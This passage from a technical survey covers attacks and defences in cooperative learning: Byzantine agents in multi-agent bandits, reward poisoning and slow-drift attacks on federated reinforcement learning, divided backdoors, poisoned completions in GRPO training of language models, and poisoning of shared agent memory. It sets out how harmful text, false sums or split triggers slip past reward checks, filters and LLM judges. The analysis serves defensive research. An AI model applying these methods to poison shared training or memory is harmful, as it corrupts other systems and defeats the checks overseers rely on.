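The earlier rule is flawed because an agent blocks others just when its own favourite arm has changed. The improved rule lets an agent block a peer only if the recommended arm has done badly and the agent's own favourite has stayed the same for some time. In the experiments, an agent at the end of phase 100, after 10,000 rounds, blocked a peer only if it had pulled the recommended arm at most 1,000 times and had kept the same favourite since phase 95.

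With this rule, the long-run regret of agent i in any connected network is of order

(malicious neighbours of i + K/n) · log T / Δ.

Malicious agents elsewhere in the network can delay the spread of the best arm, but they don't affect agent i's regret in the long run. An agent without malicious neighbours eventually does as well as it would in a fully honest team.

The simulations used random networks in which each possible link existed with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. As links became rarer, the old rule did worse than the algorithm without blocking and, against a cleverer attacker, even worse than agents that ignored one another. The new rule beat both the algorithm without blocking and the agents that ignored one another in every network. The old rule did slightly better than the new one when all agents were connected, because it blocks malicious agents more aggressively. Vial and colleagues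 used looser settings than their theorem requires because they found the theoretical ones too cautious in practice.

### Discarding extreme reports

Agents that share average rewards instead of recommendations can limit a liar's influence when they combine those averages. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023), every agent reports its average reward and number of pulls for each arm. Each agent assumes that at most f of its neighbours are Byzantine, and discards the f highest and f lowest averages.

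Suppose f is 2 and agent 7, whose own average for arm A is 0.79, receives these seven reports:

0.10, 0.15, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.85.

The two lowest reports are lies. Agent 7 discards them, along with the two highest, 0.83 and 0.85, and averages the remaining three reports with its own figure. The result is 0.78, compared with 0.63 without trimming.

Liars can keep some of their reports from being discarded by reporting less extreme values. If both report 0.77, one of their reports survives. But any false report that survives lies between two honest ones, because the agent has discarded f reports above it and f below it, and at most f − 1 of those on either side can come from the other liars. The liars can therefore shift the result only within the spread of honest averages, which narrows as honest agents collect more rewards.

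Some bias remains in the meantime. In the example, the five honest reports and agent 7's own figure average 0.80, but the two low reports lower its trimmed average by 0.02 because they make agent 7 discard two honest high ones. Zhu and colleagues prevent this bias from building up by having agents report only averages of their own rewards. If agents passed on their trimmed averages instead, each round's bias would carry over into the next.

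Trimming removes 2f reports, where f is the number of possible liars, so an agent needs at least 2f + 1 reports to have any left. With two possible liars, it needs five neighbours. But five aren't enough to guarantee a benefit, because agents also ignore reports based on too little data. An agent with 90 pulls of an arm might ignore any neighbour with fewer than 60. If two liars claimed to have pulled the arm only once, the agent would ignore them and have three reports left. That is too few to trim, so it would fall back on its own average.

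With 3f + 1 neighbours, seven in this case, at least five are honest. The honest neighbours of the honest agent that has pulled an arm least often all have at least as much data on that arm as it does, so their five reports pass the check whatever the liars claim, and one is left after trimming. So at any time, at least one honest agent benefits for each arm. This makes the honest agents' combined regret bound strictly better than the bound for learning separately, although the guaranteed improvement may be small. No honest agent has a worse bound than it would have alone.

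The improvement also has a ceiling. Trimming multiplies the logarithmic part of the usual regret bound by

κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)²,

where b is the number of reports left after trimming. The setting κ determines how much data a neighbour must have. At 1, it needs at least as many pulls as the agent itself, and at 1.5, at least two thirds as many. With κ = 1 and three reports left, the factor is 0.375. It never falls below 0.25, even in a team of thousands. The formula also shows why κ must stay below 2, because at 2 a single remaining report gives a factor of exactly 1 and no improvement at all.

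Zhu and colleagues tested five agents, one of them Byzantine, on four arms for 10,000 rounds. Every honest agent had less regret than it would have had learning alone, even though some possible links were missing and the network didn't meet the 3f + 1 condition. In a second test, with ten agents and links that changed at random, trimming sometimes did worse than learning alone. This appears to contradict the theory, and the paper doesn't explain it.

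Agents also have to know f. Underestimating it removes the protection, and overestimating it makes them discard honest reports needlessly.

### The harm that more agents can't remove

How much a team can still gain from cooperation depends on the share of its members that are adversarial. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, work this out for bandits in which d features describe each arm and the mean reward is a weighted sum of those features. M agents share information through a central server, and a fraction α of them may behave arbitrarily. Apart from logarithmic factors, each honest agent's regret is at most of order

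(α + 1/√M) · √(dT).

The 1/√M is the ordinary benefit of pooling data, and α is the price of the adversaries. This table shows the factor in brackets:

| Agents | No adversaries | 4% adversarial | 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

With 20% adversaries, going from 100 agents to 10,000 reduces the bound by less than a third, whereas without adversaries it falls to a tenth of its value. As in Qiao and Valiant's limit, adversaries can hide within the honest agents' normal scatter, and they still can when more agents are added in the same proportions. Mitra and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on the fraction of adversaries, so no algorithm can avoid it.

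### Honest agents with poisoned rewards

Blocking and the trimming method of Zhu and colleagues both assume that an agent can trust its own rewards. If an attacker lowers agent 4's rewards from arm A, blocking can make the harm worse. Agent 4 tries A on its teammates' advice, gets low rewards, and blocks the teammates that recommended it, although they could have corrected agent 4's estimate.

Trimming has a milder form of the same weakness because an agent always includes its own average. Suppose agent 4's poisoned average for arm A is 0.10 and three honest reports of 0.80 remain after trimming. Agent 4 then calculates a combined average of 0.63, which is still above arm B's 0.5. If only one of those reports remained, it would calculate 0.45 and choose B.

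Research on corrupted rewards aims to keep regret low for the victims as well. One example is Ghaffari and colleagues' algorithm, which faces an attacker with a corruption budget of C. As Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, summarise it, the regret bound for each of V agents with the same arms is

C/V + K · log² T / (VΔ),

apart from constants. With ten agents and C = 50, corruption adds about 5 to each agent's regret and 50 to the team's. In the same comparison, an algorithm from 2021 has a corruption term of V · C, or 500 per agent. The improvement fits the earlier finding that sharing rewards doesn't in itself multiply the damage.

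Hu and colleagues propose one algorithm, DeMABAR, for both corrupted rewards and Byzantine agents. It works in epochs, each about four times as long as the one before:

1. Each agent starts an epoch with an estimate of how far every arm falls short of the best one.
2. It picks arms at random, with probabilities that depend on these estimates. An arm that seems 0.1 worse than the best gets about 25 times as many exploratory pulls as one that seems 0.5 worse. The apparent best arm gets the rest of the epoch.
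3. At the end, agents exchange their totals. For each arm, every agent discards the most extreme averages, averages the rest and updates its estimates.

Each agent applies the same filter to its own record as to its teammates' records. If agent 4's average for A is 0.10 and nine teammates report about 0.80, agent 4 discards its own figure. This is the main difference from Zhu and colleagues' trimming, and it lets the method protect a victim as well as its teammates.

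The algorithm also never eliminates an arm. If corruption makes arm A look bad in one epoch, agents still pull it occasionally in the next and can correct the mistake. A given amount of corruption can cause roughly half as many extra bad choices with each later epoch.

The user has to set α, the largest share of corrupted neighbours that the filter should withstand, below one half. With ten records and α = 0.3, an agent discards the three highest and three lowest and averages the other four. As long as the true share of corrupted neighbours is no larger than α, the regret bound doesn't depend on C. If the share is larger, the bound gains a term proportional to C divided by the size of the smallest neighbourhood. Raising α also loosens every bound through the factor 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 for α = 0.1, 2.5 for 0.3 and 10 for 0.45.

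When some agents are Byzantine, the guarantee covers only the honest ones. Each agent uses only its direct neighbours' reports, because a Byzantine agent relaying a message could alter it. The bound in this setting has no C/V-style term, since a Byzantine agent can send any number of false values.

In simulations with corrupted rewards, DeMABAR had less regret than every alternative tested, while Zhu and colleagues' method lost reward at an almost constant rate. The paper describes the attacker as changing rewards of 1 to 0, which can't be quite right. The rewards were normally distributed with means of at most 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a reward of 1 would almost never occur.

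Cooperation helped less in the Byzantine test, where two agents lied and no honest agent had more than one of them as a neighbour. DeMABAR again did best, but an algorithm whose agents never communicated did about as well. Hu and colleagues think the network may have been too small to show the advantage of cooperation. This is plausible because the bound contains log² T where a good single-agent bound contains log T. Over 50,000 rounds, the extra factor is about 11, which cancels most of what ten agents can gain by sharing. Whether cooperation helps in larger networks with lying agents remains untested.

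### Rewards the attacker can't alter

Trimming works only if most of the records are accurate. If an attacker can change every agent's rewards and has a budget that grows with the total number of pulls, no way of combining those records will help.

The attacker can make both arms appear equally good, as in Shi's two possible worlds. Suppose ten agents make a million choices between arms with means of 0.7 and 0.5. To hide the difference, the attacker must change rewards by 0.2 per pull of the better arm, so a budget of a little over 200,000 is enough for the whole run. Whichever way the agents guess, their expected loss is at least 100,000 in at least one of the two worlds.

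Shi gives the agents a way out. Before it sees a reward, an agent may ask to have it verified, and it then receives the true reward. The whole team has a limited number of these checks, ν. Verified rewards form a separate record for each arm, and an agent can attach a certificate to a recommendation. A certificate is an interval that very probably contains the arm's true mean. For rewards that are single numbers, it is

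verified average ± √[log(2KNT/δ) / (2h)],

where h is the number of checks on that arm, N the number of agents and δ the probability that any interval is wrong.

A recommendation without good verified evidence has a wide interval, so teammates can ignore it no matter how good the arm looks in the ordinary records. Once the lower end of one arm's interval reaches or exceeds the upper ends of all the others, every agent switches to that arm permanently. Changes to unverified rewards can't affect this decision.

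The number of checks needed is of order K · log(2KNT/δ)/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. The factor K appears because each arm needs its own record. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks, so halving the gap quadruples the number of checks needed.

With five arms, a gap of 0.2 and a logarithm of 10, the formula gives 5 × 10/0.04 = 1,250 checks, or 250 per arm, before constants. If the best arm has a mean of 0.7, the others have means of 0.5, and the verified averages happen to be exactly right, the intervals are:

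| Checks per arm | Checks in total | Best arm | Each other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,250 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

With 1,250 checks the intervals still overlap, and with 2,500 they just touch. Each average can also be off by as much as its interval's half-width, which could make the intervals overlap again. Shi's proof therefore requires a half-width of at most a quarter of the gap, which raises the total to 10,000 checks.

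A logarithm of 10 is also too low. For ten agents, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, it is about 19, so the team needs about 19,000 checks, still less than 2% of its million choices. The agents share the checks, so each makes about 1,900, which takes 1,900 rounds if they make them all at the start. At 0.2 per wrong choice, the team loses at most about 3,800 in reward to the checks, compared with the 100,000 or more it could lose without them.

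In Shi's simulations, corruption grew in proportion to the total number of pulls. Agents that shared plain recommendations lost a lot of reward even with a moderate number of checks. Agents that shared certificates did much better once the number of checks passed the predicted threshold. The simulated checks were always correct, so these results don't show how well the method works when the checker is faulty or dishonest.

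### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Shi doesn't say where verified rewards would come from. An online shop could compare a sample of reported purchases with its bank's payment records. An operator of a sensor network could send someone with a calibrated instrument, and a robot team could have a person inspect some of its finished work. The source must be independent of the one under suspicion, because a second computer that reads the same hacked purchase counter will report the same false numbers.

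A check is even more useful if the agent also sees the reward it would otherwise have received. Agent 4 could then detect the tampering from a single difference between the two, without any intervals, and would know that its own reward channel is at fault. Shi's agents see only one of the two rewards for each pull, so they would have to compare averages instead.

The certificates protect agents from false rewards, but not from teammates that lie about their results. In Shi's proof, agents broadcast their verified rewards and trust whatever they receive, so a Byzantine agent could make up good results for arm B. A checker could prevent this by digitally signing each result. The Byzantine agent could still pass on only the results that suit it, such as B's successes and A's failures, but if the checker also numbered each agent's results, teammates would notice the gaps.

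In the example with 2,000 checks per arm, an attack on the checker itself could succeed with 600 changes, whereas concealing the better arm by changing ordinary rewards took a budget of over 200,000. Changing 600 of B's verified failures into successes would raise B's verified average from 0.5 to 0.8. B's interval would then run from 0.75 to 0.85 and the best arm's from 0.65 to 0.75, which is enough to certify B. All ten agents would switch to B permanently and lose 0.2 on each later choice, or nearly 200,000 over a million choices.

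An attacker who can only block the checks does less harm. No arm gets a certificate, and the team keeps using its ordinary robust algorithm, whose regret bound grows with the corruption budget.

A team could rely less on any one checker by taking the median of several checkers' results for each reward. As with trimmed reports, withstanding f dishonest checkers would require 2f + 1 in total, so protecting against just one would triple the work of every check. The team could also keep checking occasionally after it has chosen an arm, instead of committing to that arm for good as in Shi's algorithm. Neither measure would help if the same attacker controlled most of the checkers.

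## Poisoning when agents share policy updates instead of rewards

In some teams, agents can't compare or verify one another's rewards because the rewards are private. Hospitals that want to train a joint treatment policy, for example, may not be allowed to share patient records. Federated reinforcement learning lets agents share updates to a common policy instead. Each agent usually works in its own copy of the task, so its actions don't affect the other agents' rewards.

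### One round of federated learning

A central server coordinates the agents in repeated rounds:

1. The server sends every agent the current policy, which is a list of numbers θ.
2. Each agent follows this policy in its own environment and records its actions and rewards.
3. From this experience, the agent calculates an update g, a change to θ that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. It sends the server only g.
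4. The server averages the n updates and takes a step of size η, which gives the new shared policy: θ_new = θ + η · (g₁ + … + g_n)/n.

In some systems, agents apply several updates themselves and send the resulting policy.

Suppose ten agents choose between arms A and B, and a single number θ sets the probability p of choosing A. With a standard learning rule, the average update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two arms' average rewards. If p is 0.5 and the average rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, an honest agent's update is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075, which moves the policy towards A. An attacker who turns half of agent 4's successes from A into failures changes its update to 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.025. The average of all ten updates is still 0.065, so the policy keeps moving towards A, but slightly more slowly.

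To reverse the average through agent 4 alone, the attacker has to push that agent's reward from A below −2.2. This is the same threshold as for pooled rewards, because averaging these updates amounts to pooling the rewards behind them. But the server never receives the impossible reward. It receives one update of about −0.675 and nine of about 0.075, and has to detect any manipulation from these alone.

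### How false rewards become a harmful update

Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who alters one agent's rewards without knowing the rules of the environment or the other agents' data. At each training step, the attacker calculates how the agent's training objective J depends on each reward, and moves the rewards in the direction that lowers J fastest:

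false rewards = true rewards − ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖.

Here ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the rewards, and ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. If J were the sum of 100 rewards, an attacker with a budget of ε = 1 would lower each reward by 0.1, for an attack cost of 10. The agent trains on the false rewards as if they were real and sends the resulting policy to the server.

Many agents also share their critic, which estimates future reward, with the server. Against these agents, the attacker keeps two critics. It trains a private one on the true rewards and uses it to find the changes that would do the most harm. It trains a public one on the false rewards and sends that to the server, distorting the shared critic as well.

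Ma and colleagues tested the attack on two learning algorithms, vanilla policy gradient, which has no critic, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has one. The tasks ranged from CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, to simulated walking robots. With ε = 1, one compromised agent could disrupt learning in a team of at most three or four, including itself. In CartPole with vanilla policy gradient, the attack worked in a team of four but not in a team of five. When a quarter of the agents were compromised, it worked in CartPole teams of up to 100. With ε = 100, one compromised agent could harm a team of 100. These results resemble the pattern for pooled rewards.

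### Weighting agents by performance

The defence in the same paper gives more weight to policies that perform well. The server runs each submitted policy for ten test episodes and sets its weight to its average reward divided by the sum of all the averages. Suppose nine honest policies earn 200 per episode and a poisoned one earns 20. The poisoned policy's weight is 20/1,820, or 1.1%, compared with 10% in a plain average.

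The experiments on this defence used only two agents, one of them compromised. The defence reduced the damage in CartPole and two walking tasks but failed in HalfCheetah, a harder running task. The formula also works only if rewards are positive. If two policies average 100 and −50, their weights are 2 and −1, so the server would double the better policy and subtract the worse one.

The server has to measure performance itself. If it relied on the agents' own reports, the compromised agent could claim an average of 2,000 and receive 53% of the total weight, far more than it would have without a defence. Even if the server rejected claims above 500, the agent could get 22%. An honest agent could also unknowingly send a false report if an attacker raised that agent's rewards for bad behaviour, because a bad policy would then look successful.

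The server's test episodes therefore work like verified rewards, and they must run in an environment the attacker can't alter. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier defences for giving the server access to the agents' environments, which could expose private data. Their own defence avoids this risk only if the server has a separate environment, such as a good simulator.

### Filtering updates by distance

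A server can also compare the updates with one another. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, introduced a method of this kind called FedPG-BR. Its agents send gradients, which point in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. The method assumes that a gradient estimated from any single episode lies within a distance σ of the true one, so two honest gradients are never more than 2σ apart. In each round, the server filters the gradients as follows:

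1. It finds every gradient that has more than half of all the gradients within a distance r.
2. It averages these and picks the gradient closest to that average as a reference.
3. It keeps every gradient within r of the reference and averages the ones it has kept.

The server first tries

r = 2σ · √[2 log(2K/δ) / B],

where K is the number of agents, B the number of episodes per agent and δ the accepted probability that honest gradients are further apart than r. With ten agents, 64 episodes each and δ = 0.01, r is about 0.97σ. If too few gradients pass, the server repeats the procedure with r = 2σ.

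Fan and colleagues state that with fewer than half the agents Byzantine, every honest gradient passes, and any false gradient that passes is within 3σ of the true one. This follows if the reference is honest, but an attacker can sometimes supply it. Suppose each gradient is a single number, the true gradient is 0, and σ = 1. Six honest agents send 1, one sends −1, and three attackers send 1.4, 3 and 3. With r = 2, all ten go into the average, which is 1.24. The closest gradient is 1.4, so it becomes the reference, and the filter rejects the honest −1. When an attacker supplies the reference, the filter still limits false gradients, but only to within 5σ of the true one.

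The paper also bounds how many episodes each agent needs before the gradient becomes small. Apart from constants, the number is proportional to

1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3),

where α is the Byzantine share. A lone honest agent scores 1 on this scale. Ten agents with α = 0.3 score 0.42 and a thousand score 0.21, so larger teams gain little beyond a certain point. A small gradient also shows only that minor changes won't improve the policy much, and a very different policy might be far better.

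In the experiments, three of ten agents sent random numbers, acted at random or sent reversed gradients. On a simulated running robot, teams without the filter learned worse than a single agent, while FedPG-BR did about as well as a team of ten honest agents. It performed only slightly worse when the three attackers knew how the filter worked and aimed for the 3σ limit.

### A small push in every round

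A filter that judges each round separately can miss an attack that works slowly. Suppose the policy consists of two numbers and seven honest agents send updates scattered closely around (1, 0), such as (0.9, −0.1) and (1.1, 0.1). Three compromised agents all send the same false update, and the filter uses r = 0.5:

| False update | Plain average | Filter's decision | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
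| (−2.5, 0) | (−0.05, 0) | Rejects all three | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.09) | Accepts all three | (1, 0.09) |

The large update would have stopped the team's progress, but the filter removes it easily. The small one turns the average by only about five degrees. But if the server takes 100 steps of size 0.1, the policy ends up at (10, 0.9) instead of (10, 0). Honest updates will correct this drift if it lowers the reward straight away, but not if the reward barely changes along the way. By the time the reward does fall, the policy may have drifted towards a worse solution from which small steps can't escape.

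Comparing directions instead of distances has a different weakness, because it ignores the length of updates. A server that accepts any update within 20 degrees of the honest average rejects (−2.5, 0) but accepts both (1, 0.3) and (10, 3), which point the same way. The server therefore has to limit length as well.

The server could catch the small push by keeping a record for each agent. Over 25 rounds, a compromised agent's second number averages 0.3, while an honest agent's averages close to 0, with a typical error of about 0.02. FedPG-BR can't do this because in its model the server can't track agents from one round to the next.

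### Attacks and defences since 2021

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a trusted server by combining robust averaging with a protocol that lets honest agents agree on a result even when others send false information.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) then showed in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* that an attack on the direction of the combined update can defeat FedPG-BR. The attacker tries to turn that update as far as possible from the honest direction, whereas earlier attackers tried to move it as far as possible. To build a false update, the attacker starts from the honest result, adds an opposing change and adjusts its strength by trial and error, then adjusts the false update's length in the same way. Small deviations build up over many rounds,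 as in the example.

When 30% of the 30 agents were malicious, FedPG-BR's reward in CartPole fell from 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 if the attacker knew only the malicious agents' updates and the server's averaging rule. Older attacks did little damage to FedPG-BR, so its good results in 2021 reflected the attacks available at the time.

Fang and colleagues' defence divides the agents into groups, each of which trains its own policy with a robust averaging rule. The policies then vote on each action. If actions are numbers, the system uses the geometric median of the proposed actions, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In CartPole, five groups using FedPG-BR's rule brought the reward under attack back to 500.

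The theorem behind the vote covers far fewer attackers than the experiment included. It assumes that a single malicious agent can control its group's vote, so five groups that would all choose the same action can tolerate two malicious agents, while the experiment had nine. Covering nine would take about 19 groups, most with only one or two agents, which would remove much of the benefit of learning together. The good result with five groups therefore depended on the averaging rule within each group, which the theorem doesn't cover. *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) reports that FedPG-BR and a voting ensemble built on it both lost reward in all three tasks tested when a third of the agents were compromised, two in every group of six, with three runs per setting.

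### Why honest agents can look unusual

A lasting deviation doesn't prove that an agent is compromised. Suppose nine delivery robots drive on dry roads and agent 4 drives on ice. The nine send updates near (1, 0), and agent 4 honestly sends (0.5, 0.5) because it needs to learn to brake earlier. That is 0.71 away from the others, so a filter with r = 0.5 rejects it in every round and the shared policy never learns about ice. Raising r to 0.8 would accept agent 4's update, but attackers could then send (1, 0.6) and push the policy sideways twice as hard as before.

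Fan and colleagues assume that all agents face the same environment, which they name as a limitation. Fang and colleagues added small random noise to the rewards to imitate differences between agents, and their ensemble still worked. Such noise is a much milder difference than, for example, a road surface that changes the effect of braking.

Honest agents can send different updates even when their environments are identical. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies agents that learn a table with one value for each combination of state and action. One agent may have visited a state 50 times and another only twice, and a value based on two visits can be far off by chance. If agents report too early, the server can't distinguish this noise from an attack.

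Maity and Mitra therefore have agents hold the shared table fixed for a long period and average everything they observe before reporting. The honest reports move closer together, which leaves less room for false ones. The server then combines them with a trimmed mean. Apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the discount factor, the largest error in the table is at most of order

(1/√N + ε) / √(λT),

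where N is the number of agents, ε is now the fraction of them that is compromised, T is the number of steps per agent and λ is the share of steps an agent spends on its least visited combination. Four times as much experience per agent halves the whole error. Adding agents reduces only 1/√N.

The paper also proves that no method can avoid an error of order ε/√T, even if the server receives every raw reward. Since the algorithm comes close to this limit using only summaries, keeping rewards private needn't make the worst-case error much larger. But the result applies only to problems small enough to store in a table, and the algorithm limits the error without identifying which agents caused it.

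When agents visit different parts of the environment, an honest majority in the whole team isn't enough. If only three of ten robots ever drive on ice and two of those are compromised, the two can outvote the third on everything to do with ice. Maity and Mitra require an honest majority among the agents that can observe each state-action pair, and the server has to know which agents those are.

### A backdoor divided among participants

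Some attacks, such as backdoors, make a policy behave well until a particular condition, the trigger, appears. Such a policy would score highly in test episodes under normal conditions and receive full weight.

In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024), several attackers each contribute one part of a backdoor. The paper's introductory example is a maze in which the attackers want an honest agent to avoid the shortest path. A single attacker could train in a maze where an obstacle blocks that path, but its policy would clearly differ from an honest one. Instead, one attacker trains with only the left half of the obstacle and another with only the right half. Each can still get past, so its policy looks nearly normal. After the honest agent combines both policies with its own, it takes the longer route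 even though its maze has no obstacle.

A simplified calculation shows how harmless parts can add up. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut when its preference score is positive, and the score is

1 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 when two particular marks are visible and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0. The marks never appear in normal training, so honest agents have no reason to change the weights. One attacker gradually raises w₁ to 0.6 and another raises w₂ to 0.6. Either change alone leaves a score of 0.4 when both marks are visible, so the agent still takes the shortcut. With both changes in the shared policy, the score is −0.2 and the agent turns away. A server that tests each attacker's contribution separately finds nothing wrong, even if it knows the trigger.

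Testing the combined policy can reveal the effect, but only if both marks appear together in the test, because the score is still 0.4 with just one. Testing can also help identify the attackers if the server has kept each agent's updates and can rebuild the policy without one agent at a time. Leaving out either attacker restores the shortcut, but leaving out an honest agent doesn't. If two attackers had supplied each part, removing one of them might change nothing, and the server would have to try leaving out pairs or larger groups.

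Gao and colleagues tested the attack in two Atari games. In Breakout, the trigger made the paddle miss the ball, and in Seaquest, it made a submarine dive out of control. The divided backdoor lowered the scores about as much as one inserted whole, and agents scored much better without the trigger. These results support the claim that the attack works, but the experiments included no detector, so only argument supports the claim that it is harder to detect.

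The paper's theorem adds little support. It limits the difference between the intended backdoor policy and the combined one to 2LB, where L measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its observations and B limits the size of the triggered observations. The difference between two sets of action probabilities, as the theorem measures it, can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when LB is below 1. The paper doesn't show that this holds in the games.

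Grouping agents, as Fang and colleagues do, might separate the parts of a backdoor that is divided among attackers. If 30 agents are randomly split into five groups of six, two attackers land in the same group only 17% of the time, and even then they control just one of the five votes. Fang and colleagues tested only attacks that lower general performance, so it is still unknown whether voting stops a divided backdoor.

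## Language-model agents that learn from shared text

Agents built on language models can learn from one another by exchanging only text. In one method, participants train their models on answers that other participants wrote. In another, a team keeps records of tasks it has solved and reads them before starting new ones, which changes its behaviour without changing any model. Both methods usually judge text by whether it led to the right final answer, so an attacker can hide harmful content in otherwise correct work.

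### Scoring answers against one another

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used method for training language models with rewards. The model writes several answers, called completions, to the same prompt. A reward function scores each one, often giving 1 if it has the required format and the right final answer, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

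advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes a completion more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the completion gets the same advantage.

Suppose four completions earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the first completion is a clean, correct solution and the second is equally correct but has a harmful sentence added, both get an advantage of 1. Training then reinforces the harmful sentence along with the correct reasoning.

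When a model trains only on its own completions, a habit that doesn't affect the answer appears in right and wrong completions alike, so the rewards and penalties for it roughly cancel out. An attacker who supplies completions can attach harmful text to right answers only, so that the text is rewarded and never penalized.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this weakness in decentralised training, where participants share completions and each updates its own model. Each participant calculates the rewards itself from the known right answers, so the rewards are genuine. They offer no protection here because they depend only on the final answer.

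The attack is strongest when about half the completions in a group are poisoned. If a share q of the group is poisoned and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earns 0, each poisoned completion has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). Multiplying by q gives their combined effect, √(q(1 − q)), which peaks at 0.5 when q is one half. With only a fifth of the group poisoned, the effect is still 0.4.

Competent honest models weaken the attack. In a group of twelve completions, three of them poisoned, each poisoned completion has an advantage of 1.73 if all nine honest completions are wrong, but 0.58 if six are right. If all nine are right, the rewards are equal and the models learn nothing from the group.

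### What honest models picked up

The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, so 25% of the completions came from the attacker. In each of 100 training iterations, the participants used 32 prompts with twelve completions each. The tasks were school mathematics problems and mathematics problems to solve by writing Python code. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment five times:

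| What the attacker tried to teach | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fixed phrase | In almost 100% of completions after about 40 iterations |
| A false sum | About 90% success |
| Loading a code library that an attacker could control | Over 50% success |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Completions more than twice as long |

In the false-sum attack, the malicious participant inserted the false sum but kept the final answer correct, so it earned the full reward. The honest models then used the false sum in their own calculations and did much worse on questions that involved it. In a test on models with three billion parameters, most of the attacks took longer to succeed.

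The attacks' success also depended on how participants divided the work. The fixed-phrase attack failed with a very small malicious share when all participants answered the same prompts. When each participant chose its own prompts and wrote the whole group of completions, the false-sum attack worked almost as well with a smaller malicious share. There, the attacker can fill half of each group with nonsense that earns 0, which gives the poisoned half a high advantage.

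Hiding the right answers from the participants didn't prevent the attacks in the two cases tested. The attacker instead generated several solutions to each problem and assumed that the most common answer was right.

### Screening completions before training

The update filters used in federated learning don't apply directly, because the participants exchange no updates. Discarding completions with unusual rewards wouldn't help either, because a poisoned completion earns the same reward as a good one. It could also remove rare, high-reward completions that the models may need to learn from early in training.

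Blagoev and colleagues propose two other defences. The first works only if all participants have the same model. Each participant checks whether every token in a completion is among the 50 most likely at that point according to its own model. This check stopped the fixed phrase and the code library, but not the false sum, probably because the wrong digit was among the 50 likeliest tokens. It also missed the long completions, which the attacker had generated with the shared model. The attacker generated 80 per question and sent the longest of those with the highest reward.

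The second defence is a separate language model that acts as a judge and sets the reward of any suspicious completion to 0. In the example with four completions, rejecting the poisoned one changes the rewards to 1, 0, 0 and 0. The poisoned completion's advantage falls from 1 to −0.58, so training makes the harmful sentence less likely. In the experiments, the judge stopped the fixed phrase and the code library. The false sum spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The long completions also evaded this defence.

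The quality of the judge made a large difference. This table shows the share of completions that different judges from the same model family accepted:

| Judge | False sum | Fixed phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains before deciding | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, decides immediately | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, explains before deciding | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
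| 32 billion parameters, explains before deciding | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge used in the main experiments (first row) rejects about a quarter of good honest solutions, which training then treats as wrong. The attackers did not try to deceive the judge, so these figures may overstate how well it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

Blagoev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to distinguish malicious long completions from honest ones without a length limit. That is plausible for a single completion, but participants could also compare their records. If lengths follow a bell curve, the longest of several dozen completions is typically about two standard deviations above the mean. Ten such completions would average about six standard errors above the mean, which would stand out if the other participants use the same model. If the models differ, an honest participant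 might also produce longer completions.

Participants with identical models could also check completions by regenerating them. This requires exactly reproducible calculations and public random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. An attacker who couldn't choose the seed could no longer pick the longest of 80 attempts. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this method but leave testing it to future work.

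### Poisoning a memory of past successes

A team that reuses old records can be misled without any training. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied a malicious team member that can't edit the shared memory but can contribute to the tasks recorded there. While helping the team solve an earlier task, it adds a false claim that applies only to a later question. The claim doesn't disturb the earlier task, so the team gets the right answer and stores the whole discussion, including the false claim, as a success.

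In the experiments, three agents, one of them malicious, debated multiple-choice questions for two rounds and then took a majority vote. The team worked through ten tasks before the target question, and the malicious agent could plant its claim in up to three of them. It had the target question and a wrong answer to steer the team toward, but not the right answer.

The researchers used 100 target questions each from MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of reasoning; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. All three agents used the same model, which was gpt-5.4-nano in the main experiments and Gemma4-31B in a further set.

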